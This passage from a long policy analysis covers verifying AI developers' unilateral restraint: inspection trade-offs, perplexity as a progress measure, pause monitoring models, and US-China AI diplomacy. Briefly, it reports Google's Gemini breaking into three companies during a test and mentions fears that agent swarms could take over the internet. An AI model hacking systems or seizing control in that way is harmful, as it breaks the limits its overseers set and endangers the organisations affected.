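Outsiders are more likely to hear about staff transfers, because people update their job titles and talk to recruiters. The more than 100 people Anthropic is moving to safety and security work come from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, according to Rojas. A rival would also need to know whether Anthropic was hiring replacements.

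### Inspection that gives away secrets

A developer could settle many of these doubts by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The ease of hiding cheating doesn't by itself explain why states arm, they argue, since a state can prove its good faith by opening its bases. But sometimes no level of access both deters cheating and keeps the inspected side safe, and then the two sides race even though an agreement would leave both better off.

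In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can secretly invest in arms at a cost *k*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. The other state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the most that B can gain from keeping the agreement instead of seeing it collapse, and *G* what new arms would be worth to B compared with that collapse. Leaving out the discount for future gains, B can be induced to keep the agreement if:

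(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. It includes *λ* because the model assumes that successful arming immediately becomes public. With invented values of 0.1 for *λ*, 0.5 for *k*, 10 for *S* and 30 for *G*, cheating brings an expected gain of 2.5 and an expected loss of 1 + 9*τ*. B therefore stays honest if the chance of detection is at least one in six. If spies and satellites already make detection that likely, inspectors are unnecessary. Otherwise B has to become more transparent, which raises *τ* but also gives its rival information to use in a war or an arms race.

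Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, just as it could monitor atmospheric tests. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but it came from this fear. Likewise, a developer's refusal to admit inspectors doesn't prove that it is racing.

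AI companies have two main kinds of secret to protect. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Its algorithms are the methods used to build it, such as how the company prepares data and arranges training. Stealing the weights requires moving a very large file, but a visitor can take an important algorithmic idea just by remembering it.

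To check a pretraining pause, an inspector needs to know how many chips are working on each job and for how long, but not how the job works. To confirm that a company has stopped improving its methods, however, she has to understand them. Inspection therefore reveals less about a company's methods when the company has promised to stop a large, distinct activity than when it has promised to research more slowly.

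*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary of the paper, arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell military use from civilian use and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A frontier developer's computing meets neither condition if the same chips train new models and serve customers.

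The trade-off should still be milder between companies than between hostile states. A company that admits inspectors risks losing trade secrets rather than being invaded, and it can sue someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement. It can also choose an inspector who doesn't work for a rival.

### Evaluators and auditors

An embedded evaluator can see a company's secrets and publish only a conclusion. To confirm Anthropic's November delay, for example, an evaluator would need to see the training plan from before the decision, check a record of every large computing job since, and question staff without their managers present. She could then announce that the run had been due in November and hadn't begun, without revealing anything about the model.

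The value of an announced delay depends on how often outside evaluators would catch a false announcement. Suppose a rival thinks the developer is equally likely to be honest or exploitative, and needs to be at least 75% confident of its honesty to trust it. Suppose also that honest developers always delay and say so, while exploitative ones falsely claim to delay 80% of the time. The claim alone raises the rival's confidence only to 56%. If evaluators would expose three in four false claims, an unchallenged claim raises it to 83%, which is above the threshold, but if they would expose only one in four, it reaches just 63%.

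The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says evaluators' access has so far fallen short of what Anthropic and OpenAI promised. He welcomes the companies' commitments but says evaluators don't get everything an employee would, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. This is one critic's judgement, and he doesn't say exactly which systems are closed to evaluators, but it is what one would expect from Coe and Vaynman's theory.

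A small gap in an evaluator's access can be enough to hide a forbidden run. If she can see 90% of a company's computing, she has a 90% chance of finding the run only if the company places it at random. A company that knows which tenth she can't see will put the run there.

The public also sees less than the evaluators do. METR's report on Anthropic has redactions. Nathan Calvin, the campaigner who listed Anthropic's racing behaviour in October, suspects that the redacted material includes measurements of Anthropic's pretraining progress, though he says he has no inside information. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Calvin's view that Anthropic should release those measurements.

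Evaluators are most useful if they can publish bad news without waiting for the company, because a company's silence, even for months, is poor evidence that nothing happened. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Audits of written risk reports are weaker. Mowshowitz finds the companies' reports informative, often embarrassingly so, but he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its own separate scaling policy. An auditor can check whether a company followed its document, but the company may have made it easy to follow.

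Financial disclosure is stricter because misleading investors is illegal, but this also makes lawyers cautious. In its share prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can't treat the call as a promise that Anthropic will slow down.

### Measuring progress by perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores for successive models, which outsiders can follow over time, and argues that developers should use such scores to compare progress.

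A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower scores are better. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, define it as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood, which is *e* raised to the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, that average is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

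OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, the average that is exponentiated to get perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Models scoring below 0.8 showed sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says the test material is a fixed sample of the company's own code, kept out of training.

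Two companies can't compare their scores directly, because their models may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 300 nats. If one splits the text into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.2. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, and both models score 0.3 nats, or 0.43 bits, per byte. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes working software that does this.

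Companies must also test on the same material, since some text is easier to predict. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission, testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies could compare scores directly because they use the same tokenizer, the program that splits the text. But other developers may not want to depend on a rival's private code, and a developer that trained on the sample would get a misleadingly good score.

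A company that has promised to slow down has a reason to look less capable than it is. It could test an early version of its model or leave its best one out. Customers can't easily detect this unless the company lets them see the probabilities the model gives to each token. An outside body could hold the test material and run the tests itself, but it would need access to unreleased models.

The bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges this and gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. This makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity, though they are nearly three years apart. An outsider who judged OpenAI's pace by perplexity would have thought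 the company had almost stopped advancing. Yet on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best models rose from 147 in April 2025 to 155 that December.

Some of the series' shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. He also reports that OpenAI admits its sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve is partly an artefact. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, a small fall in perplexity may accompany a large gain in ability, so the curve could flatten just as the models become more dangerous.

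Even so, rivals can learn something from the series that they couldn't learn from products. It includes a model that OpenAI hasn't released, and it shows pretraining progress speeding up steeply in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* says OpenAI attributes the speedup mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. A company trying to appear restrained would have had little reason to publish evidence of a speedup. But with roughly one point for each model, the series is too coarse to confirm a pause of a few weeks.

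Anthropic may find it hard to publish a matching series of figures soon. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law restricts what the company can say during the quiet period after its share sale, which lasts until 14 December, and that investors might ask why the figures weren't in the prospectus.

### Chips and power

Katzke and Futerman expect that building superintelligence would require enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph during construction. Satellite monitoring reveals only what rivals can already see, so it avoids the trade-off between transparency and security. They would add auditors, whistleblowers and checks built into chips, so that one method might catch what another missed.

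They also argue that verification can be far from perfect, because states that fear a shared disaster need only moderate confidence in each other. But their inspectors would look for a project that shouldn't exist. A rival checking a pause at an AI company faces a harder task, because the company is allowed to have the buildings, chips and electricity and has promised only not to run a particular computing job.

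Power use gives some clues. A pretraining run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, while customers' demand rises and falls with the working day. But reinforcement learning also keeps chips busy around the clock, and an operator can fill quiet hours with other work. The power company could probably tell whether a cluster is busy, but not whether the job it is running is permitted.

Chips could make a slowdown easier to verify by keeping a tamper-resistant log of how long they had worked and which other chips they had exchanged data with. An inspector could then see whether thousands of chips had worked together for weeks, without learning what they had produced. No frontier developer is known to have offered such logs as evidence of a pause. Katzke and Futerman warn that monitoring will become harder if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites or to train with much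 less computing power.

### What a rival can read today

At the end of November 2026, a rival could confirm on its own that a developer had skipped a release. It could confirm a delay in pretraining only through evaluators or leaks, and it had almost no way to confirm a limit on research use.

Anthropic could easily make its delay much more believable without exposing its weights or methods. METR or another evaluator could certify when the company decided to wait, when the run had been due to start, and how large the biggest computing job was in the meantime. Publishing the size of that job would also show whether the "smaller" experiments were really small.

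A developer could also build fewer data centres. Rivals could check this from photographs, planning records and chip orders. It would limit pretraining, later training and internal use, but it would take a year or more to have much effect, and no frontier developer is known to have offered to do it.

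## Whether an exchange of steps can keep up with AI progress

Checking a rival's pause can take weeks or months, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. The nuclear rivals had more time. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days in 1991, and in 1963 negotiators initialled a treaty 45 days after Kennedy's speech. AI executives reply much faster. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to Amodei's September essay within nine hours, and OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after his November one. But GRIT requires actions, which take longer to carry out and check than these written replies did.

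### How far AI moves during an exchange

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. Length means how long the task would take a skilled person. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become, at that rate, during several of the exchanges described earlier.

| Exchange | Time taken | Task length at the end, compared with the start |
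|---|---|---|
| Rivals' replies to Amodei, 2026 | 9 hours | 1.002 times |
| Gorbachev's answer to Bush, 1991 | 8 days | 1.05 times |
| Kennedy's speech to an initialled treaty, 1963 | 45 days | 1.29 times |
| US answer to the Soviet test halt, 1958 | 7 months | 3.4 times |
| Gorbachev's test halt, which the US never joined, 1985–87 | 19 months | 27 times |

Checking is also slow. METR began reviewing Anthropic in mid-August and published its estimate of the company's speed only a few weeks before Amodei's second essay. If a check takes three months, then by the end of it the models can do tasks 68% longer than the ones they could do at the start.

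In September Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If each step and its answer took six weeks, there would be time for four to eight rounds. By 30 November eleven weeks had passed, and no rival was known to have answered with restraint of its own.

GRIT is faster than this suggests, because the initiator can take more steps of the same size without waiting for an answer and has to wait only before taking a larger one. But if AI progress is speeding up, steps of the same size won't be enough for long.

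### What six weeks is worth

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The length of tasks that AI models can do doubles about every 122 days, so it would grow by about 27% in six weeks. A model that could do 16-hour tasks at the start would be replaced by one that could do 20-hour tasks.

Six weeks is also nearly half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic may have lost less ground than that. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley estimates that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn slowed it by about the same amount. OpenAI wasn't responding to Anthropic, but if he is right, the gap between the two companies hardly changed.

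A single delay also doesn't change the rate of progress. Once the run begins, task length can keep doubling every four months, just six weeks later. To stretch the doubling time to five months, a developer would have to add a month of delay for every doubling. Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Gaining one year would take nearly nine six-week delays.

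Even the 27% figure rests on the false assumption that postponing a training run postpones everything else. Smaller experiments, new chips and further training of existing models can all recover part of the lost time.

Delaying one model may also delay every later one, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't help build its successor. This matters more if AI already does much of the research. According to the Associated Press report on the delay, METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. METR estimated that work on well-specified tasks now moves twice as fast as a year ago. If the same is true of Anthropic's research as a whole, six weeks of research now achieves as much as twelve weeks did then.

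### Surviving a rival who cheats

Osgood's initiator could survive being cheated because its safety didn't depend on being ahead. In the earlier example, country A has 400 missiles and needs 150 to deter an attack. If B secretly builds 100 more, A can still retaliate, and it has time to discover the cheating and respond. A lead in AI gives no such protection, because it disappears when the nearest rival catches up.

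A company that loses its lead may not get it back if AI speeds up AI research, because the new leader's better model helps to build the next one. Even a company that stays six weeks behind would fall further behind in ability as progress accelerated. With the length of tasks that models can do doubling every four months, the leader's models can do tasks 27% longer than the follower's. If the doubling time fell to two months, the difference would be 61%, and at one month the leader's models could do tasks 2.6 times as long.

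There are signs that this acceleration has begun. Anthropic says it has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The day before Amodei's essay was published, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Both companies have a commercial interest in making such claims, but METR's finding also suggests acceleration.

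Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the acceleration in a scenario that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, so a six-week delay equals about a tenth of the time needed for the first half but nearly half of the time needed for the second. Gan also places three quarters of the danger in the second half. If that is right, a developer gives up the most by holding back when the danger is greatest. However, the main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements.

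So far, leads in AI have been short, and companies have been able to recover from falling behind. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, soon accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Investors expected the lead to keep changing hands. Anthropic launched another model later that month and completed its record share sale in November, so falling behind for a few weeks did it no lasting harm.

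Anthropic had also survived a longer delay. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as admitting that keeping Mythos from the public for four months probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic could still use Mythos internally, so it gave up sales and market position but kept the model's help with research.

Copying makes a lost lead easier to recover. Developers learn from each other's publications, products and former employees, and some train their models on a rival's output (distillation). But copying may be getting harder. Dearnaley thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, and that those companies have begun to fall behind as a result. A leader that kept its best model inside the company to do research would leave rivals even less to copy. The short leads of the past are therefore good evidence that a company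 can survive a delay of weeks now, but weak evidence about a time when AI does most of the research.

### Who should go first

In a note to his second essay, Amodei accepts that his "Race to the Top" also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully than for the leader. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues from this that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less excuse for speeding up the race by trying to stay first.

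The leader does have more room to stop. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress from copying the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it draws closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. If the same ratio held between companies, one with a three-month lead would have six months before its rival drew level. A six-week halt would use up about a quarter of that time.

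Gan calculates that if the leader pauses alone for those 12 months but continues its safety research, it uses up its lead and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. That is nearly as low as the 27% when both sides pause for a year. But Gan assumes here that whichever side finishes first also ends the danger from the other's AI. If both sides carry on until they finish, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

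How the leader slows down can matter as much as whether it does. One rule Gan tests resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait, but researchers must keep using an older model for months. The rule lowers the risk from 75% to 68% for a leader with no rival, but raises the total risk from 80% to 87% when a rival is racing behind. This is because most of the delay comes late, when both sides have very capable models and the follower can catch up. The result is a reason for such a wait to cover rivals too, as Amodei's proposed law would for American companies.

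Some people argue instead that the trailing side should stop first. If it is almost certain to lose, it gives up little by stopping, and a leader that no longer fears being overtaken can slow down. To see when this makes sense, suppose the trailing side values its own victory at 10, the leader's victory at 6 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 40%, but it falls to 20% if the trailing side stops and the leader then slows down.

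| Trailing side's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs | Value of racing | Value of stopping if the leader slows | Value of stopping if the leader races on | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.84 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 20% |
| 30% | 4.32 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 60% |
| 50% | 4.80 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 100% |

A side with a 10% chance of winning should stop if it sees at least a 20% chance that the leader will slow down in response. With a 30% chance of winning, it should stop only if it sees at least a 60% chance of that response, and with an even chance it would gain nothing by stopping. The threshold also depends on how much the trailing side fears the leader. If it valued the leader's victory at 3 instead of 6, the threshold for a side with a 10% chance of winning would rise from 20% to 70%.

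The argument therefore suits a side that is far behind and doesn't much mind the leader. It fits the leading AI companies poorly, because they are only months apart and each has a real chance of finishing first. There are also several of them, so the leader could relax only if all its close rivals stopped and it could see that they had. Between near equals, a leader's restraint is at least better evidence of good faith, because the leader gives up a position it could have exploited.

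### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

Gan mainly asks how long two rival countries could maintain a pause they had both agreed to. During the pause, each country stops research that makes AI more capable, continues safety research, and pays for monitoring. Either can cheat in secret, but if the monitors detect it in time, the other country restarts its own capabilities research and both are back in a race.

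The payoffs for each country are 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1.0 for racing, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. Let *d* be the chance that the monitors catch a cheat in time. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d*. This is no more than 2.5 if *d* is at least 32%, so monitors can deter cheating even if they miss most cheats.

However, the monitors have to detect a cheating country before it catches up. When they have less time, they must look more intensively, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the pause is worth keeping only while a cheating country would need at least 6.89 months to catch up.

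This time gets shorter during the pause even if both sides obey the rules, because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later makes the same progress in less time.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, in expected findings per month | Most that either side will pay for |
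|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The two limits meet at month 18.9, after which each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way:

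- If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it, the pause lasts until month 25.5.
- If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the pause never begins.
- If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the pause lasts only until month 10.9. Doubling computing power every three months instead of six has the same effect.
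- If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months. The pause then never begins unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

The last case looks most like the leading American companies, which are a few months apart and all have enormous data centres. But Gan's payoffs are meant for countries competing for strategic control, and a company may have less to gain by cheating.

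None of these dates is a forecast. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values the countries place on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The monitors never raise a false alarm. Their inspections also reveal no secrets, so the model leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare. At the minimum level of monitoring, an attempt to cheat would have a 68% chance of succeeding. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, although in the same scenario the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

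The result is especially sensitive to how dangerous the race is. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the scenario, in which racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the pause works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Safety research during the pause eventually reduces the danger of racing enough to make the threat believable.

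The finding that catch-up time shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it holds whenever computing power grows during a pause. This poses a difficulty for GRIT, because Osgood wanted to begin with steps that needed little inspection and expected suspicion to fade until both sides would accept more inspection. In Gan's model, the need for inspection grows but trust never does, though that view of trust may be too pessimistic. Rivals who began with loose checks would have to tighten them quickly, and the initiator couldn't assume that a step that was safe in the first month would still be safe in the twentieth.

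Limiting chips as well as research would deal with the cause. If neither side added computing power, one that cheated would need as long to catch up at the end of the pause as at the beginning. No frontier developer is known to have offered this.

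## Unilateral AI restraint between the United States and China

Governments could limit chips more effectively than companies could, because they control exports and can set rules for every developer in their territory. But by the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to slow AI development. They had agreed to discuss its dangers, warn each other of serious incidents, and keep people involved in military decisions.

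### From Washington to Shenzhen

President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments would also open a channel for messages about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to a Cold War hotline, such as the one set up in 1963. The announcement didn't make clear which incidents would call for a message or what each side would have to share.

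Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods would be useful, but it would not require companies in either country to train models more slowly.

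Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and said the United States had yet to publish its own account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, but the agreement means little until either government says what the guardrails are.

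Bessent gave the most specific result afterwards in a CNBC interview, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This goes further than the agreement President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is still an agreement only in words, because Bessent described no weapon that either side would change and no way to check compliance.

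### Why neither government will slow down

On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI and anything else that would restrain AI. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said he didn't want to destroy its potential, though he accepted that it had some bad elements. In September he had given another reason, that the United States might lose its lead if it adopted new guardrails.

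If Trump mainly fears losing the lead, Chinese restraint that he could verify might change his mind. But if he thinks slower AI is a loss in itself, he would want to continue even if China stopped, so no Chinese signal could help. The two countries would then be in deadlock, as Washington and Moscow may have been over nuclear testing in 1985.

On 14 September, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei's first essay on pacing. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had called for cooperation with China in the essay, but had also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The state-run newspaper Global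 Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a faster start on a system to manage AI security risks. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports that in the same period he accused some countries of using "national security" as a cover for denying others advanced technology. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* adds that Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but treats international competition separately and is unwilling to accept outside limits on it.

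Beijing's stated objection is therefore more to unequal terms than to a slower pace. That leaves some room for an offer on more equal terms, though a government determined to race could raise the same objection.

### Restraint in how AI is used

Patell and Guest want the United States to be able to promise credibly that it won't use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. The promise is meant to keep a frightened adversary from starting a war to stop American AI. The United States could keep it without slowing down or giving up its lead, because their definition of restraint doesn't include choosing not to build such AI or letting rivals keep up. But this kind of restraint would do nothing about accidents, since a promise by the US government can't bind an AI that has escaped its control.

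Their list starts with steps that the United States could take soon:

- **Diplomacy.** Assurances are cheap and prove little, but regular talks can show whether American aims are changing.
- **Model specifications.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave.
- **Weapons secrecy.** The Defense Department could stop hiding weapons developed with AI from all but a few members of Congress.
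- **War powers.** Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. It would need to draft the law carefully, because an AI attack might involve no soldiers and be over within a week, and a 2014 bill would have missed it on both counts.

The more speculative steps would be harder to undo. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its commitment. It could program missiles to disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace, or fit military data centres with a switch that cuts their power if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

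Partial reassurance may still be enough. In the model, an adversary that goes to war early loses *c*, and one that waits and is then overpowered loses a larger amount, *V*. War is worthwhile only if the chance of being overpowered is above *c*/*V*. With invented values of 20 for *c* and 100 for *V*, that threshold is 20%. If Beijing were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would stay at peace only if it thought Washington less than 20% likely to use that advantage. But if Beijing saw a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and a 60% chance that the United States would then gain it, Beijing would wait even if it thought Washington 60% likely to use it, because the overall chance of being overpowered would be 18%.

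This suggests making such commitments early, because they are sufficient only while there are doubts that may disappear as AI improves. But some of the steps could alarm the governments they are meant to reassure. If the Pentagon published special rules for weapons invented by AI, other countries might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

### Resilience and shared research

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, who also wants to prevent a war over AI, objects to a 2025 proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under this proposal, each great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to superintelligence. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. He adds that each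 side would grow more suspicious of the other and might attack by mistake.

Mazarr proposes instead that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make itself less vulnerable. He emphasizes this last measure most. It includes dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to cope with disruption.

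The promise is the only form of restraint in Mazarr's plan, and it limits attacks rather than development. Mazarr is comfortable with continued investment because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single advance letting one country dominate. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up casts some doubt on that expectation. His plan could also make a later slowdown harder to verify, because inspectors would struggle to count data centres that a country had hidden and scattered to protect them.

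Rendall and colleagues survey measures that would limit AI itself, many of them based on nuclear proposals. These include a worldwide moratorium, an international agency, and a single international project modelled on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. All of these require an agreement, and Rendall and colleagues expect them to face some of the obstacles that have long hindered the nuclear versions. They also warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would weaken any limit based on chips.

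They do recommend one step a country could take alone, sharing its research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States would gain from sharing this research even if China gave nothing back.

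This would be a safe first gesture in Osgood's sense. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Washington would therefore have to choose what to share, and tests for dangerous behaviour would probably be a better start than training methods. Sharing research also wouldn't change the pace of development.

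### Chip controls and mixed signals

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. The department wanted to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures.

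In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty. If the United States wants China's help with AI safety while denying it computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

A reasonable defence of the chip controls is that if they keep China further behind, American developers could pause for longer without being overtaken. In that respect the controls work like the deterrent in Osgood's strategy. But unlike a deterrent, which hurts the rival only if it attacks, they hold China back whatever it does. Unless Washington says what would lead it to relax them, Beijing can't get them relaxed by showing restraint.

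The controls also affect how Beijing interprets restraint by American companies. Chinese officials could see Anthropic's November delay as a sincere safety measure, a sign of technical trouble, or part of a campaign for rules that would preserve the American lead. They also may not distinguish the company from the US government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

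Suppose a Chinese official thinks the Americans are as likely to be sincere about safety as to be trying to contain China. He considers a delay like Anthropic's twice as likely if they are sincere, so his belief in their sincerity rises from 50% to 67%. Then he reads about the new chip rule, which he considers three times as likely if they want containment. His belief falls to 40%, lower than before the delay. These numbers are invented, but they show how a government department can unintentionally undo the effect of a company's restraint.

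Washington's friendlier signals are confusing too, because Beijing can't easily tell whether a looser chip rule is a conciliatory gesture, a favour to Nvidia, or the result of a quarrel among officials. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the trip, saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel, complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict other Nvidia chips.

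### A possible first step for each government

Since Trump has ruled out restraining AI itself, a plausible American first step would have to concern exports. For example, he could announce in January that the United States would add no new chip restrictions on China for 90 days from 1 February. He would keep the existing restrictions and invite China to respond however it liked.

China could start by announcing that for 90 days no Chinese company would publish the weights of a model better at hacking than those already available. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and nobody can recall.

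| Osgood's rule | United States: no new chip restrictions | China: no weights for stronger hacking models |
|---|---|---|
| Announce first and leave the reply open | Yes | Yes |
| Stay safe if the rival does nothing | Yes, existing controls remain | Yes, developers can still train models and sell access |
| Choose something the rival can check | Yes, from published rules | Yes for public releases, no for private use |
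| Keep control of conciliation | Only partly, because Congress can act | Mostly, through regulators |
| Offer convincing evidence of good faith | Weak | Weak |

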